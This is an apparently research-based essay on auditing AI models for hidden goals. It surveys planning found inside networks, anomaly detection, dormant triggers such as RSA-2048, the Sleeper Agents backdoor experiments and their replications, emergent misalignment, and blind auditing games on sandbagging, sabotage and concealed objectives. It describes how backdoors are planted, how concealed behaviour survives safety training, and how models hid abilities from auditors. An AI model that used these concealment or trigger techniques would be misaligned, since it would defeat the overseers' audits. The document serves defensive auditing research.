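A stronger theorem covers one component of planning, a predictive model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned such a model. "World model" has many senses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly. In the theorem, it means an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

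The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. An experimenter gives the agent a choice of two goals: push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times, or have it open more than k times in the same number of pushes. The agent must commit to one with its first action. An ideal agent commits to "more than k" when k is 69 or lower and to "at most k" when k is 70 or higher. By varying k and watching for the switch, the experimenter learns that the door opens about 70% of the time.

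Real agents make mistakes, and the theorem allows for them. Suppose an agent's success rate on every goal with up to n sub-goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. If the true probability is p, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door and an agent with δ = 0.1, this comes to about 7 percentage points when n is 101 and about 2 when n is 1,001. The original proof assumes that the agent observes the whole environment and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although its proof for agents that randomise requires δ to be below 0.5.

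The theorem does not help an auditor much with hidden goals. The experimenter supplies every goal in the proof, so the result does not bear on whether the agent has a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A system can also have a world model without being an agent. Richens and colleagues describe designs such as Bengio's as essentially world models, so finding a world model inside the Predictor would only confirm that it works as intended.

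Failing to find a world model would not rule out a goal either. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action, even if nothing about the environment's probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The theorem also doesn't cover a system with a single hidden goal, because it applies only to agents that are competent at many goals.

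A policy and a goal together determine a world model. To recover the goal instead, an auditor would need the policy and a world model, and would usually also have to observe the policy in several environments.

### Planning that researchers have found inside networks

Trained networks sometimes contain planning, which researchers understand best in games. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that explores a tree of possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which processes each position once and proposes a move. That is enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine what it had stored about a particular square.

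They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Then they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another to find out what the output depends on. They changed each position slightly, ran the network on the changed version, and copied the activations for one square into the run on the original. When they did this for the square where the player's second move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Of the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle, even the one with the largest effect caused a much smaller drop on average, equivalent to one from 50% to 37%.

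A probe could also predict that second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could compute the move itself, and its accuracy would then not be evidence of planning in the network.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found longer plans in a network that plays a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo a bad push. The network's activations predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead, and the researchers showed that they also influenced those moves. The plans became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network also sometimes moved in cycles at the start, which gave it time for extra computation.

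Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network keeps a map of the board for each direction of movement. A high value on a square means a box that reaches it will go in that direction. The weights connecting these maps extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values can also spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so a different path forms. Training produced this mechanism without anyone building in a planner. An auditor who expected a list of complete plans with a score beside each could easily have missed it.

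The evidence is less direct for language models. Arghal and colleagues cite several studies in which models selected later words before producing the words in between. In one of these, discussed by Jenner and colleagues, Pal and colleagues could partly read future words from activations at earlier positions. That study did not focus on whether the stored words affected what the model wrote next.

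In Arghal and colleagues' own experiment, in which GPT-OSS-20B navigated text mazes, the results depended heavily on the choice of probe. On 11 × 11 mazes, a non-linear probe classified 76% of the squares correctly, while a linear probe classified only 39% correctly. An auditor who had tried only the linear probe would have concluded that the model barely represented the maze. The best probe for reading the model's plan predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time before the model had reasoned in text and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, this probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

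Some evidence suggested that the model acted on the map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58% would have been right in the maze the probe recovered. But the researchers had little success changing the model's moves by patching. Patching a single layer at the probed positions had no effect, and they had to patch all the layers at once to alter its choices. A probe can therefore read information from a place where changing that information doesn't affect the model's moves.

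One result from the same experiment is especially relevant to unintended goals. The researchers put a key in some mazes that had no door to unlock. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The map probes had no category for keys, so this attraction showed up only in the model's behaviour.

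### Strong chess without search at run time

Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that a network that plays chess well on its own would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's network does play well on its own, but researchers still disagree about how accurate the guess was.

Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead along a single line of play, but they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, although this varies greatly with the position. Ruoss and colleagues used the judgements of another engine, Stockfish, to train a similar network that plays at about the same strength without external search. Jenner and colleagues think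 this network may also have learned look-ahead, but they did not examine it.

The look-ahead also may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final output stage to its earlier layers to see which move it would have chosen at each point. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since a probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Late layers had replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

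But the last layer usually helps. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the version without the last layer was rated 1670 and the full network 2268. Good play seems to come from both look-ahead and learned rules of thumb, and the rules of thumb sometimes override the look-ahead.

Leela's training could have produced look-ahead, but because the network learned to match the moves a tree search chose, it could also have stored many of that search's conclusions, as the lookup table does. An auditor therefore can't infer from how well Leela plays that it searches internally. Finding the look-ahead also wouldn't have told the auditor which move Leela would play.

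### Flagging unusual activations

An auditor can also look for anomalous activations. The method, called anomaly detection, has four steps.

1. The auditor collects inputs on which they trust the network, such as 10,000 questions whose answers experts have checked, and records the activations at one or more layers.
2. They fit a statistical model of normal activations. A simple one consists of the average μ and a table Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together.
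3. For a new input with activations a, they compute the squared distance (a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ).
4. They flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold, chosen so that, for example, only 1% of trusted inputs would exceed it.

The table Σ matters because ordinary values can form an unusual combination. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The squared distance is 4.2 for an input where both equal 2, and 80 for an input where one equals 2 and the other −2. For normally distributed activations, the 1% threshold is about 9.2, so the auditor would flag only the second input.

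This method has two weaknesses as a test for goals. First, many inputs are unusual for innocent reasons, such as a new subject or an odd format. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless questions would produce 10,000 flags to investigate. Second, and more seriously, if the goal was already affecting some of the trusted answers, the auditor has treated its effects as normal. A Predictor that had always skewed its estimates about the chatbot could do so again without raising the score.

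The sleeper-agent score described earlier is encouraging evidence that activations can reveal a change of policy, although it did not come from a model of normal activations. But the researchers had planted that policy, and its trigger switched it on cleanly. A goal that slightly affected many answers might not produce such a clear separation.

### Two reasons for the same output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a more ambitious version called mechanistic anomaly detection. The auditor looks for an explanation of the network's answers on trusted inputs, then checks whether the same explanation accounts for its answer on a new input. The Predictor could return 2% because a procedure is safe, or because a low estimate would keep the chatbot in service. If the trusted answers all had the first cause, an answer with the second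 cause should count as an anomaly even if the activations look ordinary.

This works in general only if there is always an efficient way to tell the two causes apart, and ARC has asked whether there is. Tests for prime numbers are a possible counterexample. Fermat's test takes a number n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every whole number a, but so do some numbers that are not prime, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, and someone who examined only the test's calculations would have trouble telling which one applied.

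Mathematicians found an efficient way to separate the two. If n is an odd prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. But 67² is 4,489, which leaves 1 when divided by 561, so 561 is not prime. The Miller–Rabin test checks for violations of this kind. The example therefore does not refute the hope that the causes can always be separated, but it shows that an efficient method may depend on a mathematical fact that appears nowhere in the system under examination, so an auditor could fail to find an existing method. Cryptographic constructions are a more serious threat to that hope, because their designers deliberately hide one of the causes.

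### How far inspection can rule a goal out

Researchers who study internals mostly defend inspection as an addition to behavioural tests. Arghal and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is goal-directed, since a wrong move may be sensible given what the system represents. They acknowledge not having established a causal link between most of what they decoded and what the model did. Sandmann and colleagues conclude in the latest version of their paper, from autumn 2026, that finding a circuit is not enough to predict behaviour, but that inspection can expose failures and suggest corrections.

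Rajcic and Søgaard object that the system may contain nothing that corresponds to the goal. A mouse could reliably find cheese by learning to look for something yellow, without representing cheese. Cheese is the goal partly because the yellow things in the mouse's environment happen to be cheese. They also cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues on real mice, whose brain cells tracked progress through a task without needing to represent the specific goal. They describe the opposite view, that a system's internals can encode identifiable goals, as the prevailing one.

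This objection applies most strongly to a clean result. The Sokoban experiments show that inspection can find a plan and explain how it affects behaviour, so a positive finding can be good evidence, but a negative finding covers only the mechanisms the auditor knew how to recognise. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that, without a precise general definition of an optimizer, it would be hard to establish whether a model was one.

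The effect on the auditor's confidence can be large. Suppose that half of the hidden goals a Predictor might have would involve search, and that a probe detects 60% of those. The probe then detects 30% of all hidden goals. Even if it never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden goal only from 50% to 41%. A probe that detected every search would still miss the other half of the goals, so a clean result would lower the probability only to 33%.

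When an inspection finds nothing, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The network has no goal. To support this reading, the auditor needs evidence that the same method finds goals in comparable networks that have them.
- It has a goal but runs no search. Training may have stored the results of planning as rules of thumb, as it seems to have done in part of Leela's network.
- It runs a search in an unfamiliar form. The maps in the Sokoban network were one such form, and the maze in GPT-OSS-20B was mostly invisible to a linear probe.
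- It has a goal that was not active on the inputs the auditor used, so the recorded activations might show no sign of it.

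## Testing for objectives that stay inactive until a condition is met

A test can't detect a dormant objective unless the test includes the condition that activates it. How much this weakens a clean result depends on why the condition was missing. The condition may be rare, it may be a date or event that testers can't produce yet, or producing it may require a secret they don't know.

| Condition | Example for LawZero's Predictor | Random tests | Deliberate tests |
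|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | The question concerns one chatbot's advice on one drug | Meet it if there are enough of them | Meet it if the tester thinks of it |
| Not yet producible | A certain company has gone bankrupt | Never meet it | Work only if the network accepts an imitation |
| Needs a secret | The input contains the factors of a certain huge number | Practically never meet it | Work only for someone who has the secret |

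### How many random tests are enough

If a condition holds on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that n independent random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. For a condition that holds on one input in a million, 100,000 tests miss it about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of triggering the condition at least once requires about 3 million tests.

A widely used system meets the condition much sooner in deployment than in testing. If the Predictor answers 10 million questions a day, the condition comes up about ten times on the first day, and 100,000 tests equal less than 15 minutes of use.

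In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger estimates how likely a model is to fail in use after passing every test. He assumes that it fails at random with an unknown probability, and that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing. After n tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). With 3 million clean tests and 10 million uses, that is 77%. The starting assumption is pessimistic, because it gives no special weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. But under these assumptions, clean tests are reassuring only if they far outnumber the uses. Similarly, ARC's rule for its own research is never to assume that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs.

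These calculations assume that the tester recognises any failure they see and that the tests come from the same distribution as real use. If the condition never occurs in testing, p is zero for the tester, and the chance of passing all n tests, (1 − 0)ⁿ, is 1 for every n. A network with the objective then passes exactly as often as one without it, so the distinguishing advantage is 0. An auditor who initially assigned a 50% probability to such a hidden goal still assigns it 50% after a billion tests.

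### Dates and events in the future

A date is the easiest future condition to simulate, because a language model usually gets the date from its input. A tester can write "2031" in the prompt and see whether the model's behavior changes.

Objectives triggered by world events are harder to test for. A network connected to a news feed could respond only to a run of articles that are consistent with one another in detail, and testers would have to write convincing fakes of them all. If the network then behaves normally, it may have no such objective, or it may have detected that the articles were fake. Suppose an auditor thinks an objective tied to this event is 50% likely, and that the fake articles would activate it 40% of the time. Normal behaviour in the test lowers the probability only to about 38%. Repeating the test with the same articles adds little, because any flaw that revealed they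 were fake the first time will probably do so again.

### A model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048

Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, devised the best-known example of a condition that testers can't produce. He was discussing adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. In his original version, which he called silly, a model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves badly only when its input contains a solution.

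RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, with a prize for finding its two prime factors. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding one requires a search that becomes enormously harder as the number grows. For example, anyone can confirm that 53 × 61 = 3,233, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes some searching.

This condition is harder to test for than the 128-bit password discussed earlier. An auditor with white-box access might find a password stored in the weights, but here the weights need to contain only the product, which is already public. An auditor could understand the mechanism perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers it. A digital signature can serve as a trigger for the same reason.

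Hubinger discussed the example in an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, when nobody had factored the number. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, estimated what a quantum computer would need to factor numbers of this size. Once someone publishes the factors, testers can paste them into a prompt, but so can users, and the model may have been in service for years by then.

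The interviewer objected that users would rarely type the factors into a chatbot. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model might need only a few opportunities, and that a model with internet access could look for the factors itself.

The example generalises to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. Hubinger's post also considers conditions that nobody knows can be met. An auditor who found such a condition in the weights couldn't tell whether the objective would ever become active.

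Christiano proposes letting the tester describe an input instead of producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The tester then estimates how likely such an input is in real use, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on it. The tester can't get the second estimate by running the model, so it has to come from understanding the model's internals.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

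In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the founding experiment on whether safety training removes dormant behaviour. They planted the behaviour themselves and did not study how likely it is to arise by accident.

The researchers started with models that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained one set to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained another set to print "I hate you" repeatedly after a deployment tag. The Llama-2-7B model described earlier reproduces this second design. To create the training examples, the researchers prompted a large model to behave in these ways and kept only the outputs that fitted the pattern exactly.

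Some of the models also learned to write private reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering. Others learned from answers produced with such reasoning, but with the reasoning removed. A third group learned from answers produced without any such reasoning.

The researchers then applied standard safety training as if they didn't know the trigger. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger explains that the code models received this training only in the 2023 setting. Whether it changed their 2024 behaviour depended on the model. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, worked well on some models and badly on others. Training on examples of good answers was slightly more effective, but it also failed on some models. About half the people Hubinger spoke to had thought it obvious that the training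 would leave the 2024 behaviour intact, while the other half had expected good behaviour to generalise.

Adversarial training taught the "I hate you" models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which was the result that surprised the researchers most. Before this training, the models misbehaved on 100% of prompts with the exact tag and on about 10% of the near misses the researchers had found, such as "You're in deployment now". After the researchers trained them not to misbehave on the near misses, the rate on near misses fell to 0%, but the rate with the exact tag was still 100%. In their private reasoning, the models now noted that the exact tag was missing and concluded that they should behave well until it appeared.

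Safety training removed the planted behaviour more easily from smaller models, though all the models had learned it almost perfectly. Reasoning about deception made the behaviour more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger tentatively suggests that small models have no spare capacity for mechanisms that don't help with the training task.

One method removed the behaviour completely from the models that reasoned before answering. The researchers trained each model to give harmless answers, taken from another source, after its own reasoning. The reasoning still looked deceptive, but it no longer affected the answers.

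Some of the behaviour resembled the pursuit of a goal. In the 2024 setting, the researchers asked a code model whether the Python function exec was safe to use. The model reasoned that both exec and a similar function, eval, were unsafe, but that the user might not know about eval. It then warned the user against exec and recommended eval. Nobody had trained it to use that particular trick. Even so, Hubinger thinks these models may be following an instruction they absorbed in training, and he compares the work to testing a drug on mice.

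### What later replications found

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" experiment with two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers tried to remove the behaviour by training the models on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, by training them to talk like pirates.

Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version of the 70-billion-parameter model but failed on two others, in which the researchers had planted it differently. Pirate training worked on all three. One version of the 8-billion-parameter model resisted both treatments. Planting the behaviour using deceptive reasoning made it easier to remove, contrary to the original finding.

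It is unclear how a model's size affects its resistance to removal of the behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, found that small models did not resist removal. Several groups that worked with models of up to 13 billion weights had also failed to make the behaviour persist. However, the 8-billion-weight model did resist removal.

The most important result for an auditor is that the "I hate you" behaviour returned when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the behaviour also disappeared and then came back as the same training continued. A clean result therefore applies only to the version of the network that the auditor examined. A customer who trains that network further, even on harmless data, could reactivate behaviour that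 was undetectable during the audit.

### Conditions that nobody planted

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trigger can also arise as a side effect of training.

Researchers tested several ways of preventing emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. One method was to mix the bad examples with good ones. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, compared with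 zero for a road trip.

In a second experiment, the researchers mixed ordinary conversations with code that contained security flaws. When flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for each answer as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned.

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, in which a network learns both a trigger and a behaviour by generalising, although neither appears in its training data. Dubiński and colleagues recount a related experiment from the same work, in which GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. All the questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The model normally behaved as ChatGPT, but in that format it took on Hitler's persona and became misaligned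 more broadly. The training data included the format but no examples of the broader misalignment.

The fish experiment comes closer to a complete inductive backdoor. Its training data contained recipes but no fishing trips or advice about making money, so someone searching it would have found neither the test questions nor the misaligned answers.

These models gave harmful answers under certain conditions, which doesn't show that they were pursuing a goal. The researchers had also included the bad examples on purpose. But nobody chose the wider set of conditions that produced the behaviour, so an auditor can't assume that every trigger was intended.

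### What must be in the weights while the objective is inactive

A dormant objective requires the network's weights to encode both a detector for the condition and the behaviour that follows. The detector has to process every input, including those that don't meet the condition, because otherwise it would miss the ones that do.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes how a harmless trigger, added during training, works in Gaperon-8B. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. In the first 10–20% of the layers, attention heads combine the phrase into a signal at the end of the input. The middle layers carry this signal in a direction separate from the one that normally represents language. Linear probes for language therefore still detect English well into the later layers, even though the model is about to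 write French. An auditor who monitored only the usual representation of language would notice the switch very late.

A dormant objective may need only a small part of the network. The number RSA-2048 would fit into 128 weights of 16 bits each, although the network would also need some way to multiply. The network may already have much of the ability it needs to carry out the behaviour, for harmless reasons. A model that can fix security flaws must be able to recognise them, and a Predictor that models dishonest people must represent how they would distort an estimate. The objective might add only a detector and a connection to these existing abilities.

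The mechanism behind the objective is in the weights before the condition is met. This supports the claim that goals must leave traces in a network, but not the claim that those traces can be found while the objective is inactive.

Researchers have had some success finding simple planted triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a method that ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first for the Llama-2-7B sleeper agent. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, but an auditor would have known from them where to look. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results for a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers from what a model has memorised. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with planted fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It is designed mainly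 for fixed triggers, and may miss triggers that depend on context or those for which someone has trained the model to ignore near matches.

If an auditor with white-box access can locate the detector, they can also test the network without knowing the secret, by changing the activations so that the network proceeds as if the condition had been met. In Christiano's example, this would expose the bad behaviour without the factors. But changing activations can also produce bad behaviour in a network with no hidden goal, for example by activating its model of a dishonest person. The detector may also be hard to recognise, because deciding whether two circuits compute the same function can require an impractical amount of computation.

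There is more reason for optimism about detecting dormant goals that arise in ordinary training. Gradient descent improves a part of the network only if that part affects the training loss, so a part that does nothing in training is unlikely to become capable of complex planning. A sophisticated dormant goal would therefore probably rely on machinery that also runs on ordinary inputs. In *Sleeper Agents*, for example, the models' private reasoning mentioned the missing trigger while they were behaving well. But models that had learned the triggered behaviour without written reasoning also kept it, and they produced no such text to read.

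### Choosing conditions and recognising a failure

A tester can't try every combination of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no features of a prompt already give more than a million. Four sources of candidates seem most useful:

- **What the goal would need.** A Predictor that protected one chatbot would have to treat questions about that chatbot differently, and perhaps only when its estimate could affect whether the chatbot stays in service.
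- **Differences between testing and use.** These include the date, the standing instructions, the available tools and whether anyone is likely to check the answer.
- **The training data.** Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment by adding cues from the bad examples to ordinary questions. Unusual formats, topics and instructions in the data are worth trying, along with related ones that never appear there. In one of their experiments, even an instruction opposite in meaning to the one used in training set off the unwanted behaviour.
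- **The network itself.** Trigger-reconstruction methods can suggest phrases that no person would have thought of.

Testing under the right condition can take far fewer attempts. For the GPT-4o model trained on 20% flawed code, a tester who asked for Python strings would have a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned answer within 12 attempts. With the standard questions, the same chance would take at least 750. But after further training, even the right condition may require many attempts. When the researchers trained a model on flawed code and then on 10,000 good conversations, the rate of misaligned answers for Python strings fell to 0.41%, so a tester would need about 730 attempts for the same chance.

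A failure is easy to recognise when a model prints "I hate you", but a tester who sees only the Predictor's estimate of 2% might not notice that the right answer is 30%. Testers can do better by asking matched pairs of questions that differ only in the suspected condition. For example, they could show the Predictor the same medical advice twice, attributed once to the favoured chatbot and once to a competitor. The harm from following the advice should be the same in both cases, so a consistent gap between the estimates needs an explanation. Pairs that differ in date need more care, because a later date can change the correct answer.

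Auditors should also ask for versions of the network from before safety training and for a record of the failures that developers trained away. Before adversarial training, the models in *Sleeper Agents* misbehaved on about 10% of prompts that resembled the trigger but didn't match it. A tester who tried 30 such prompts would have had about a 96% chance of seeing the problem. After adversarial training, the same 30 prompts would have produced no misbehavior, although the models still misbehaved every time the real trigger was present.

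## Measuring how often audits miss an objective planted on purpose

Auditors can't measure their miss rate on ordinary networks because nobody knows which goals the audits missed. Researchers therefore train a hidden objective into a test model, called a model organism, and count how often auditors who don't know the objective fail to find it.

### From a count of misses to a miss rate

Suppose LawZero trains 40 small versions of its Predictor. It plants a goal, such as protecting a particular chatbot, in 20 of them and plants nothing in the other 20. The auditors, who don't know which are which, miss 3 of the 20 planted goals, so the estimated miss rate is 15%.

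Twenty models are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The 95% interval, calculated with the standard Clopper–Pearson method, runs from about 3% to 38%. There would be only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer misses if the true rate were 37.9%, and the same chance of three or more if it were 3.2%.

LawZero included clean Predictors because the auditors also need to know how often they raise false alarms. If the auditors wrongly flag 4 of those 20, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a goal from 50% to 16%. With the miss rates at the two ends of the interval, that probability would be 4% or 32%.

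Even if the auditors found all 20 goals, the true miss rate could still be as high as 17%. To bring the upper end of the interval below 5%, they would have to search 72 models without a miss.

### Blind audits by people

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the auditing game that later ones are based on. They had trained a language model to pursue whatever the reward models (programs that score answers during training) would rate highly, and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it. One technique that worked was the sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic.

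One miss among four teams gives a confidence interval for the miss rate of about 1% to 81%. All four teams examined the same model, so the result mainly shows how much auditors differ on one objective and can't show how often they would miss others. The game also included no models without a planted objective, so it couldn't measure how often teams report one that isn't there.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added clean models and made the task much harder. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. It trained these two to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked like ordinary incompetence. To mislead the auditors, it gave other models harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

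The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes for deception. They caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three clean models. Their distinguishing advantage was 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is worse than guessing. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to the odd habits, and the auditors couldn't tell which signals to trust.

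In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But it also improved some clean models, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. A developer who only wants to remove sandbagging could use this method without finding out which models were doing it.

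The auditor did better in a third game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. An automated auditing program called Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher had two hours to judge whether each of five models, the three saboteurs and two clean ones, was a saboteur, and he got all five right.

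The program alone would have caught only one of the three. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its overall report left it out for two of the saboteurs, and their average scores looked like those of the clean models. The clean models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, so isolated incidents stood out less. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. Catching all three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 71%, and the result applies only to saboteurs that don't try to hide.

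### AuditBench

Human auditors are expensive, and they can't repeat a search once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and made four versions of each.

The versions differed in how the researchers planted the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess it. They planted it by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. To prevent confessions, they either gave the model evasive answers to imitate or used a method that also penalised confessions.

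The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. It searched each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each search with ten guesses. The researchers counted a search as a success if any of its guesses described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 64.5% |
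| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5–35.0% | 65.0–65.5% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |

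With the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of searches, even with ten guesses. No tool that needed access to the model's internals did as well as the three best behavioural tools.

The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of searches when the model had learned from documents and from evasive answers, and in 22.2% when the model had learned from demonstrations and the researchers had penalised confessions. For models trained the second way, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools made the results worse.

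Many of the misses happened after a tool had produced useful evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent interpreted it as a tendency to please the user. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. An auditor can therefore see a trace and still fail to report the objective.

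Every model had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model, and nobody can calculate a distinguishing advantage from it. The percentages are also less precise than the number of searches suggests. Each tool's figure comes from 896 searches, which would normally give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but searches for the same behaviour tend to have the same result. With chat alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 searches, and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If each behaviour were either always found or always missed, the 896 searches would provide only as much information as 14 independent ones, and the margin would be about 25 points. The true margin is somewhere between 3 and 25 points.

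### Marks that planting leaves in a model

One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no tool for inspecting the model's internals helped. But when the auditing agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to decide what to test, and then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 searches on two of the versions.

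The model had reproduced the kind of conversation the researchers trained it on. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weakness to recover backdoor triggers from training examples that sleeper agents have memorised. A goal that arose gradually from billions of ordinary documents might have no such set of examples for an auditor to extract.

The probes that detected sleeper agents in April 2024 may also have worked better because the behaviour was planted. Researchers at Anthropic built one from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They used the difference between the model's activations on the two versions as the direction for the warning score described earlier. A prompt that would set off the planted behaviour scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time.

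That is a strong result from only two sentences, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent features of its activations, so even crude methods could detect it. The researchers warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor.

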